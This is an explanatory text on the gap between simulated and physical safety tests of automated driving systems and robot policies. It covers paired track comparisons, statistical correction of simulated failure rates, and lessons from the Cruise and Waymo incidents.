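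## Comparing simulated verdicts with physical tests

A traffic model fitted to recordings would make the simulated crash rate more realistic, but the crashes would still be simulated. The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding physical test. The differences that matter most for judging a safety claim are those that change a pass to a failure or the reverse.

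Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two kinds of mismatch between simulated and real results. *False confidence* occurs when a system passes in simulation but fails in the corresponding real situation. A *false alarm* occurs when a system fails in simulation but the failure does not happen in reality. False confidence leaves a danger in place, while a false alarm leads engineers to look for a defect the car does not have.

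### How to run a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the developer runs the same driving software through the same scenario in a simulator and on a test track. The developer sets the pass criterion first, then picks scenarios that the track's equipment can reproduce. These should include scenarios the software passed in simulation, scenarios it failed, and a few near the boundary between passing and failing. Each scenario needs several runs in both settings, because the same set-up can produce different results.

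Track equipment is imprecise too. If a dummy pedestrian starts moving half a second late, the developer should rerun the simulation with the same delay before attributing a mismatch to the simulator.

The results go into a table with four cells. Here is an invented example with 100 scenarios:

| | Physical pass | Physical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated pass | 88 | 6 (false confidence) |
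| Simulated failure | 2 (false alarms) | 4 |

The simulated and physical verdicts agree in 92 of the 100 scenarios, only 2 more than if the simulator had passed every scenario. Of the 94 scenarios that passed in simulation, 6 (6.4%) failed on the track. Those 6 make up 60% of the 10 physical failures. Both percentages describe false confidence, but reporting only one can make the same simulator look good or bad. A report should therefore give the counts for all four combinations of simulated and physical verdicts.

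The 60% also depends on how the developer chose which scenarios to test physically. Physical tests are expensive, so a developer may track-test a much larger share of its simulated failures than of its simulated passes. If it chose randomly within each row, the row percentages are still valid, but the column percentages are not unless it corrects for the uneven selection.

### Perception, motion and other road users

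A mismatch shows that the simulator differs from reality in some way that matters, but it does not show where.

A simulated verdict may not match the physical test because of a *perception gap*, a difference between simulated and real sensor readings. For example, a rendered image has less noise than a camera image, and a simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one. To test for this gap, engineers can bypass the sensors in both settings and give the driving software the true positions of nearby objects. If the mismatch disappears, the perception gap was the cause.

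An *actuation gap* is a difference between how the simulated car and the physical car move when they receive the same commands. Engineers can measure it by recording the steering and throttle commands from a physical run and replaying them in the simulator.

Simulated road users may also behave differently from real ones, and a track test usually cannot reveal this. A dummy pedestrian on a motorised platform and its simulated copy both follow a script, so they can match perfectly without either behaving like a person. Detecting the difference requires data from real traffic, such as the highway recordings in which the crash rate of Huang and colleagues' policy rose to 9%.

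### A hesitating pedestrian in simulation and on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran paired simulated and physical tests of Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. The physical tests used a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ, at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The simulations used a detailed virtual copy of part of that site.

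In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers vary: the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 metres directly ahead of that centre is almost touching the car.

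Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 random combinations of the three numbers, and about 2% were unsafe. They took seven cases to the track. Two were simulated failures, three were passes with parameter values close to those of failures, and two were passes surrounded by other passes. Eight people spent half a day setting up, and about 25 runs took another half-day. The published results cover 23 runs:

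| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance on the track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure A | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 m |
| Failure B | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 m |
| Pass near failures A | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 m |
| Pass near failures B | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 m |
| Pass near failures C | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 m |
| Pass among passes A | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 m |
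| Pass among passes B | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 m |

In physical tests, 5 of the 8 runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although it had stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation.

That case had a robustness value of +3.35 in simulation, higher than the +2.95 of one of the two cases the team considered safest, so its margin gave no warning. The failures at similar parameter values were a warning. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to check the results of similar scenarios as well as a scenario's own margin.

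Fremont and colleagues replayed the logs and traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, where the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and going first. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. In the run with the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

A person started the dummy by hand after a countdown, so its timing was never exact. Fremont and colleagues took four runs with accurate position data and simulated each one again five times, using the timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch between two paths in position or time. Simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the repeated simulations differed from one another by about 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the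 real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. They conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for simulation alone to support guarantees about the real car.

### What 23 runs support

The sample is large enough to suggest that the simulator helped in choosing track tests. If the simulated verdicts had been unrelated to the track results, a split at least this uneven would have occurred less than 1% of the time.

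The track test by Fremont and colleagues is too small to establish how often simulated verdicts hold on the track. They report that the track verdict matched the simulated one in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) of cases that failed in simulation, and in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%) of cases that passed. The 95% confidence intervals are 24% to 91% for the failures and 68% to 99.8% for the passes. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 23 runs as independent, although the runs came from only seven cases. Both cases that failed in simulation were unsafe at least once on the track, and so was one of the five that passed.

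The sample also cannot show whether the simulator found most of the dangerous cases. The team tested two of about 26 simulated failures on the track, but only five of about 1,268 simulated passes. If the team drove every case once and the observed rates held, the simulated failures would produce about 16 unsafe runs and the simulated passes about 85, so most of the unsafe runs would come from passes. But the interval for the passes extends from about 2 unsafe runs to about 400. The estimate of 85 is also probably too high, because three of the five tested passes were close to the failures.

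### Scaled cars and the source of the gap

Full-size track tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers use model cars. An early example, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), used a 1:16-scale car that follows an 11-metre indoor track using a camera. The study tested three neural networks while distorting the camera images with blur, artificial fog, changes in brightness and other effects. In 285 pairs of runs, the outcome was equally severe in 58%, worse on the physical track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical track.

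With image disturbances designed to steer it off course, the car did worse in simulation than on the physical track in 16 of the 36 pairs, and did worse on the physical track in none.

The study did not test exactly the same software in simulation and on the track, which weakens it as a paired comparison. Each network had one version trained on simulated images and another trained on real ones. The steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths differed, so a developer who compared only steering would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

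Stocco and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of physical tests by repeating only the simulated passes in which the network had been most uncertain. This selected 42 of the 86 tests and caught 21 of the 25 physical failures. They put the missed failures at 5%, which matches four out of all 86 tests, but four is 16% of the physical failures.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a similar car to find out which part of a simulation causes the mismatches. They compared four settings:

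- *software-in-the-loop*, in which everything is simulated
- *vehicle-in-the-loop*, in which a physical car drives on the track but its software receives simulated sensor readings
- *mixed reality*, in which the car uses its real sensors and a program adds simulated obstacles to the readings
- a fully physical test

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steers from camera images and had learned from real ones. The other detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road. In an easy scenario, with obstacles on straight sections, both systems passed every run in every setting. The harder scenarios produced these failures:

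| System and scenario | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

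For the camera network, the full simulation produced only false alarms in one room and only false confidence in the other. No fixed safety margin could correct both errors, because the test would have to be more lenient in the first room and stricter in the second.

The actuation gap was large. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. Using a physical car removed almost all of this error, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the bend until it received real images. When the researchers repeated the bend test with the true obstacle positions, the depth-sensor system passed all eight runs in both the full simulation and the physical test. Perception therefore explains the mismatches on the bend for both systems.

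The percentages are rough because each cell has only three to eight runs. The researchers caution that the small car, simple tracks and limited rendering may have made the perception gap larger than it would be elsewhere. The depth-sensor system's 4 failures in 8 runs show why repeated physical runs are necessary. If its true failure rate is 50%, a team that stopped after three runs would have a one-in-eight chance of seeing no failure and wrongly reporting that the simulator was right.

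### Repeated runs and second simulators

Repeated runs can differ in simulation too. Fremont and colleagues' simulator was deterministic, but five simulations with identical settings still produced different paths. They suspect the differences came from either Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Software testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites earlier work that found flaky tests to be quite common in driving simulation. A developer who finds flaky tests should report how often each scenario fails instead of a single verdict.

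Repeating a simulation cannot reveal an error that affects every run, such as brakes that are always too strong, but a second simulator might. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system on a 70-metre road with three bends, which stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others.

The MultiSim method searches for failures by running each candidate scenario in an ensemble of simulators and favouring scenarios in which the simulators agree. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, meaning they did not depend on one particular simulator. The figure was 47% for searches with a single simulator, and 65% for a method that searches separately in two simulators and merges the results.

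Agreement between simulators makes a failure more believable, but it is weaker evidence for a pass. If none of the simulators models glare, a camera system can pass a low-sun test in all of them even if glare would make it fail on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue more generally in their review that the benefits of combining simulators do not establish agreement with physical outcomes.

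*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) saves computing time by predicting when two simulators will disagree. It first runs a sample of scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slower, detailed one, then trains a classifier on the paired results to predict whether the verdicts will match. During the search for failures, a scenario goes to the fast simulator only if the classifier is sufficiently confident of a match. If that confidence threshold is too low, the search can miss failures that occur only in the detailed simulator, which are the more serious kind of disagreement.

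One of the three scenarios used to test SimFusion is close to the running case: a lane change on a straight highway with two to five lanes, with a lightweight two-dimensional simulator as the fast one. On average over all three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many validated failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. These failures were validated in the detailed simulator, not with a physical car. The developer could pair highway-env, as the fast simulator, with a detailed one to see where the extra detail changes the verdict, but would still need to compare the detailed simulator with reality.

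### The missing evidence about verdicts

Few studies of the reality gap report verdicts. For their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap and 222 report some kind of evaluation. The most common measures, used in 107 studies, concern sensor readings or perception, such as the similarity of two images. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses, and 8 report pass/fail rates or how often the automated system had to disengage. Most of the studies (188) mention no public code, data or other material that would let outsiders check the results.

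A study of how spray affects lidar has no need to report collisions, so these counts do not measure the quality of the studies. But a more accurate sensor model improves a safety test only if the old model's error changed what the car did and that change affected the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies had established both. They call for collections of paired runs that cover all four cells of the table and separate routine scenarios from those near the pass/fail boundary.

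For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees judged simulators by purpose. A simulator that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. Some critical failures happened only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions, and no interviewee reported a generally effective solution.

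Another source of mismatch, according to one interviewee, is that a neural network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a car's computer. The version in the simulator may therefore differ slightly from the one in the car, so a paired comparison should use the converted network in both.

The interviews show that these problems also occur in companies that build full-size vehicles. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common the problems are, especially as seven of the interviewees came through the researchers' own contacts.

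### Better graphics or evidence for each claim

One view is that the reality gap is mainly a graphics problem, which more realistic images will solve, and some good evidence supports it. Stocco and colleagues suspected that poor photorealism was a main cause of their mismatches. Lambertenghi and colleagues' camera network stopped failing on the bend once it received mostly real images. On a common similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and the mixed images scored 0.93.

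But better images would fix only part of the gap. They would not correct a simulated driver who reacts instantly, or timing errors such as an omitted braking delay. Even a short delay can turn a narrow simulated pass into a collision on the track. Images that look alike to people can still produce different responses inside a neural network, as the 2026 review points out.

The alternative is to show, for each safety claim, that the simulator is accurate in the respects that matter to it. When the depth-sensor system received the true obstacle positions, the simulated and physical verdicts matched, and the typical difference between the simulated and physical paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulator was therefore good enough to test whether the planner could avoid obstacles in known positions on that track, but it was unreliable for testing the complete system.

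The main objection to checking each claim with physical tests is the amount of work. The day of testing at GoMentum covered only one scenario, and a company may have hundreds of claims and a new software version every few weeks. A simulator that was accurate in every respect would save most of that work, but the company would still need physical tests to confirm its accuracy, and the results would apply only to the conditions tested. Checking each claim separately fits the evidence better, and it lets developers use their track time for the claims where an error would do the most harm.

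### A paired test for the lane-change policy

In the running case, photorealistic images would not change any verdict, because the policy receives a table of exact positions and speeds. On a physical car, a perception system would have to fill in that table, so the test would include its errors and delays. The track would have room for only a few of the 50 surrounding cars, so the developer would have to use soft dummy vehicles for the nearest ones and state that the others were missing.

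All 1,000 episodes ended in a pass in simulation, so repeating them on a track can reveal false confidence (a simulated pass that fails on the track) but not false alarms (a simulated failure that passes on the track). To check for false alarms, the developer needs simulated failures, which the search for crashes can supply.

If the developer picks 60 of the 1,000 episodes at random, runs each once on the track and sees no collision, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 5% of such simulated passes would fail under those track conditions. At the GoMentum pace, the 60 runs would take eight people two or three days, and probably longer because each episode needs a different arrangement of cars. Reaching 0.3%, the bound from the simulation, would take about 1,000 physical runs without a collision, or 40 days. With only a few dozen physical runs, the developer can learn more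 by using them to correct the simulated results statistically than by treating them as a separate test.

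## Correcting simulated results with a few physical trials

Before correcting a simulator, a developer needs to know how far its results are from the real ones. Published comparisons often report instead whether the simulator ranks several policies correctly.

### Correct rankings, wrong failure rates

Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms, which can repeat a physical test many times without endangering anyone. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used videos to build simulated copies of real tabletop scenes, then ran up to five policies on seven tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. The policies are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

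Agreement was measured by the Pearson correlation between real and simulated success rates, which equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the two rates have no linear relationship. The average over the seven tasks was 0.911, which is high. But the correlation doesn't depend on where the line lies or how steep it is. If every simulated success rate were half the real one, the correlation would be 1 and almost every simulated failure rate would be wrong. Estimating a real failure rate from simulation requires *calibration*, meaning that a simulated success rate of 80% corresponds to a real one of 80%.

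Four of the results show how little the correlation says about calibration:

| Task | Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Correlation across policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put marker in cup | π0 | 40% | 40% | 0.995 |
| Stack dishware | π0 | 100% | 34% | 0.883 |
| Store marker | π0.5 | 60% | 20% | 0.915 |
| Clear table | GR00T N1.7 | 8% | 28% | 0.810 |

In the dishware task, the simulator greatly underestimated performance, and a developer who relied on it would have rejected a policy that never failed in the real trials. The policies for this task had trained on real demonstrations and had not adapted to simulated images, which may explain part of the gap. The same simulator overestimated performance on clearing the table, so a developer can't assume that its errors on a new task will be on the safe side.

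The correlation of 0.883 is also weak evidence about ranking, because it comes from only three policies. If the simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation at least this high would still occur about one time in six.

Other simulators rank policies less well. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three conventional simulators with real tests of five policies. Their average Spearman correlations with the real results, which consider only the order of the policies, were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. VLA-Arena, one of the three, ranked the policies exactly as the real tests did when the instructions were reworded, but its ranking had zero correlation with the real one when the lighting and image quality were changed. Briefly training the policies in the best simulator raised that simulator's average correlation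 from 0.70 to 0.875.

### Simulators learned from recordings

A conventional simulator needs a shape, a weight and a friction value for every object. World models, or *learned simulators*, instead learn from recordings to predict what the camera will show after each action.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a simulator in two stages. One network learned to compress camera images into small arrays of numbers and reconstruct the images from them. A second network learned to predict the next compressed image from the most recent ones and the robot's actions. To test a policy, the simulator shows it an image, predicts the image that would follow the policy's action, shows it that image, and repeats. Errors can build up because each prediction becomes an input to the next, so they added a little noise to the inputs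 during training to teach the network to work from imperfect images. The simulator remains stable for more than ten minutes.

Learned simulators can rank policies very well. For *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies in a learned simulator, starting from the opening images of real robot tests, for 4,186 runs in total. A vision-language model scored each run's progress from 0 to 5. Compared with the real leaderboard, the scores reached correlations of 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman), so the two rankings were almost identical. The whole comparison took about 100 hours of computing on a data-centre graphics processor.

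A progress score is excellent for choosing between policies, but it isn't a success rate. If an object vanishes from the generated images halfway through a run, the policy still gets credit for the progress it had made. This avoids penalizing the policy for the simulator's error, but it doesn't show whether the policy would have finished the task.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned simulators on small scene changes that make a policy fail. The reference was a conventional simulator, not a real robot. In one case, the reference success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned by 80 degrees instead of 60. Four learned simulators predicted that the policy would do better after the change, one predicted no difference, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 400 of the 420 predictions understated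 the change in success rate.

Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs because success changed sharply between them, so the simulators may do better on ordinary scene changes. But a safety test has to detect sharp changes. The simulators were also sometimes too pessimistic. Rotating a book another 10 degrees reduced reference success from 100% to 70%, while three learned simulators predicted 0% in both positions.

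The ranking results are weaker here too. Across 20 two-armed tasks, the best learned simulator had an average correlation of 0.60 with the reference success rates, while repeating the reference runs gave 0.94. The results probably differ from RoboWorld's partly because Jeon and colleagues compared overall scores from many tasks, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each task, which is closer to what a developer needs for a claim about one task.

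### Adding the average difference

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if the developer measures its error. Let F be the simulated result in some condition and Y the real result in the same condition, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then Y = F + (Y − F), and the same holds for the averages:

average of Y = average of F + average of (Y − F)

The average of F is easy to estimate because it needs only simulation, but the average of Y − F needs paired simulated and physical tests. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates the two averages separately and adds them. Astronomers can use it to classify galaxies, with people labelling a few images and a computer model labelling the rest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots in a method called SureSim.

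Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of 1,000 simulated runs. The developer then tests it in 50 further conditions, each both in simulation and physically, and gets 49 simulated and 44 physical successes. The average difference is (44 − 49) / 50, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 88%.

If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(variance of F / N + variance of (Y − F) / n)

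where N is the number of simulated runs and n the number of pairs. Suppose the one simulated failure among the pairs was also a real failure. Five pairs then have a difference of −1 and the other 45 have a difference of 0, which gives a variance of 0.09. The pairs contribute a standard error of 4.2 points and the 1,000 simulated runs only 0.4. The 95% interval is therefore about 8 points either way, from 80% to 96%. A million simulated runs would leave it almost unchanged. Without the correction, the developer would have reported 98%, give or take 1 point, which is precise but probably wrong.

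The 50 real trials alone give the same estimate, 88% (44 of 50), with an interval of about 9 points either way. Adding the simulated results narrows that interval by less than a point. This simulator passes nearly everything, so its results do little to predict which real trials will fail.

A simulator helps much more if it fails in mostly the same conditions as the robot. Suppose it fails in five of the six conditions where the robot fails and in one where the robot succeeds, and its success rate over 1,000 runs is 88%. Only two of the 50 pairs now disagree. The estimate is still 88%, but the interval shrinks to about 6 points either way. Without simulation, an interval that narrow would take about 117 real trials.

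In general, simulation can narrow the interval only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. The dishware task does not meet this condition. The robot succeeded in every real trial, so the real results did not vary, while the simulated ones varied a lot. Correcting the simulator's 34% would give the right answer on average, but with more uncertainty than the real trials alone.

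### What SureSim saved

The intervals above rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough when only a few pairs disagree. SureSim uses a method that is valid for any sample size. For each possible average, say 70%, the program simulates a gambler who bets against that value as the results come in. If 70% is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by ten. The program rules out every value for which the gambler's money grows at least tenfold, and the remaining values form a 90% interval.

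Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a simulated copy of each from a single photograph. They also used as many as 2,100 more objects in simulation only. One of the two policies had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects. The other was π0, which they had trained further on seven objects. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

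A single run can succeed or fail by luck, so paired real and simulated results can disagree even when the simulator is accurate. Badithela and colleagues therefore averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly shifted object positions for each real starting position. This made the simulated result in each pair more stable without extra real trials.

They used 60 pairs at a time and repeated the analysis with 100 random selections:

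| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three easier positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation within pairs | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the tomato policy, the average width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. Getting the narrower interval from real trials alone would have taken at least 75 trials instead of 60. That reduction is useful when someone has to reset the table by hand after every run, but simulation doesn't come close to replacing real trials. More simulations would not have narrowed the interval much further. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated runs of π0, SureSim's interval barely shrank after the first 5,000.

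The last column is the most relevant to safety. It uses the same robot, simulator and policy as the middle column and leaves out only the hardest starting position. Without that position, real failures were rare, the correlation disappeared, and simulation no longer helped. The correlation in this table compares individual trials of one policy, whereas those in SimFoundry and RoboWorld compare policies, so a simulator can rank eight policies almost perfectly without being able to predict which trials of the best one will fail.

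In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a larger improvement on a real grasping task. In one set of 20 real trials, the policy π0.5 succeeded 55% of the time. Prediction-powered inference corrected this estimate to 66%, close to the 65% measured in a large real sample. Across three sets of 20 trials, the method reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points.

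The improvement was probably partly luck. Simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs. With that much disagreement, the formula above gives a standard error of about 12 points for a correction based on 20 pairs, slightly more than the 10 points for 20 real trials alone. Three sets are also too few to measure a standard deviation well.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Prediction-powered inference corrects a simulator's failure rate. Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether the simulator's rate is close enough to the real one to begin with. They call it *Risk Estimation Fidelity* (REF). The assessor chooses a tolerance ε and a permitted error α, and the simulator passes if

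probability(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

Both estimates are failure probabilities per scenario, and the runs don't have to be paired. In their example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. The car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88. Under a bell-curve approximation, the probability that the difference is within 2 points is 83%, so the simulator fails the test.

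The assessor then doubles the simulated runs to 4,000 and gets 102 near misses, which raises the probability to 91%. Most of this increase comes from the higher near-miss rate (2.55%). If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 84%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real scenarios. After the simulator is improved, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which brings the probability just above 95%, so it passes.

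In the final step, 50,000 runs with the improved simulator give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval for the simulator's rate from 2.69% to 2.98%. The 500 real scenarios alone give an interval of roughly 1.8% to 5.0%, and passing the test does not narrow it. Zhao and colleagues say that using the simulated result to assess the real car also requires evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and development.

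A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also generous for a rate of 3.4%. With large enough samples, it would accept a simulated rate less than half the real one. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in real safety cases, and that missed hazards are worse than false alarms, although the test treats both alike. Equal rates can also come from different failures. If the real car has its near misses in rain and the simulated car has the same number at night, the simulator passes, but a table of paired results would show the mismatch.

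### Unrepresentative pairs and missing failures

The accuracy of the correction depends on how the pairs are chosen. SureSim draws the paired conditions at random from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and that distribution has to match the intended use. Suppose a simulator overstates a car's success rate by 5 points on dry roads and by 40 on wet ones, and a fifth of the intended driving is on wet roads. The correct adjustment is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 points. If all the physical trials take place on a dry track, the developer subtracts only 5 points, and the interval doesn't account for the error.

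Even careful experiments can only approximate this requirement. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching simulated copies, so they took the additional simulated objects from a different source. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.83 to about 0.78. Which figure is better depends on which set of objects is closer to the ones the robot will handle.

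Rare failures cause a worse problem. Suppose the developer of the lane-change policy repeats 60 of the clean episodes on a track without a collision. No simulated run crashes and every difference between simulated and physical results is zero, so the simple formula gives a crash rate of 0%, plus or minus zero. The zero-failure bound of about 5% still applies, and the simulated runs don't lower it, because runs that never crash give no information about which physical runs will crash. Zhao and colleagues give a similar warning about REF. When failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also misses them can pass the test.

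The developer can learn more from the 60 track runs by measuring an event more common than collisions, such as time gaps below one second. Suppose these short gaps occur in 10% of the 1,000 simulated episodes. In a separate random set of 60 pairs, they occur in 6 simulated runs and 9 physical runs, including the physical runs of the same 6 episodes. The corrected rate is 15%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points, compared with 9 points using the physical runs alone. This supports a claim about short gaps under the track's conditions. To estimate a crash rate, the developer would also have to know how often a short gap ends in a collision, and 60 runs without a collision are too few to show that.

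## Checking the claim against deployment records

A driving system in public service drives much farther than it would in any track test. It encounters conditions nobody thought to simulate, and regulators record some of what goes wrong. Anyone can use these records to test a company's simulation-based safety claim, but they first have to work out how each incident bears on the claim.

### Three explanations for an incident

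The starting point is the claim as it stood on the day of the incident, including the software version, the operating conditions and the definition of a failure. There are then three ways in which the incident can expose a weakness in the claim:

- The tests left out the condition.
- The tests included the condition, but the simulated car passed where the real one failed.
- The failure definition left out the harm, so a test would have counted the same behaviour as a pass.

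More than one explanation can apply. A company can tell the first two apart by searching its test records for similar scenarios and replaying the incident in the original simulator with the original software. If the records contain nothing similar and the simulated car also fails, the simulator was good enough but the tests were too narrow. If the simulated car passes, the simulator gets something important wrong, and running more scenarios in it would not have helped.

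Outsiders can rarely do this because they have neither the test records nor the simulator. They can more easily check the failure definition by asking whether the incident would have broken a rule such as "no collision".

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

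The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its collision detector wrongly registered a side impact. The car stopped, then began to pull over one-twentieth of a second later, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that several errors had combined. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was.

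A "no collision" rule would detect the first impact but could miss the dragging. In highway-env, for example, the episode ends at the first crash, so a policy's behaviour after a collision never affects the result. Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, and a test that checked only whether the car reached the roadside and stopped would have scored it as a success.

Koopman's reconstruction does not cover what Cruise had simulated, so it cannot be used to determine whether the tests omitted this kind of crash or the simulator gave the wrong result. Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian, but those remarks do not show what Cruise had tested. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

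### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's robotaxis began to break this rule in a new way after a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

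Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which comes to roughly 17 million miles from the release's wide deployment in mid-September to mid-November. If those citations were the only cases, a million miles of similar driving would have had about an even chance of containing none. There were probably more cases, since *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone.

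None of the incidents covered by the recall involved a collision, so every one would have passed a "no collision" test. The recall report does not mention simulation. It describes the evidence for the software fix as "successful validation", without saying what Waymo tested.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. Simulating only the driving software could not have revealed this failure, because it depended on a person's mistake. The tests would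 have needed a simulated assistant who sometimes answered wrongly.

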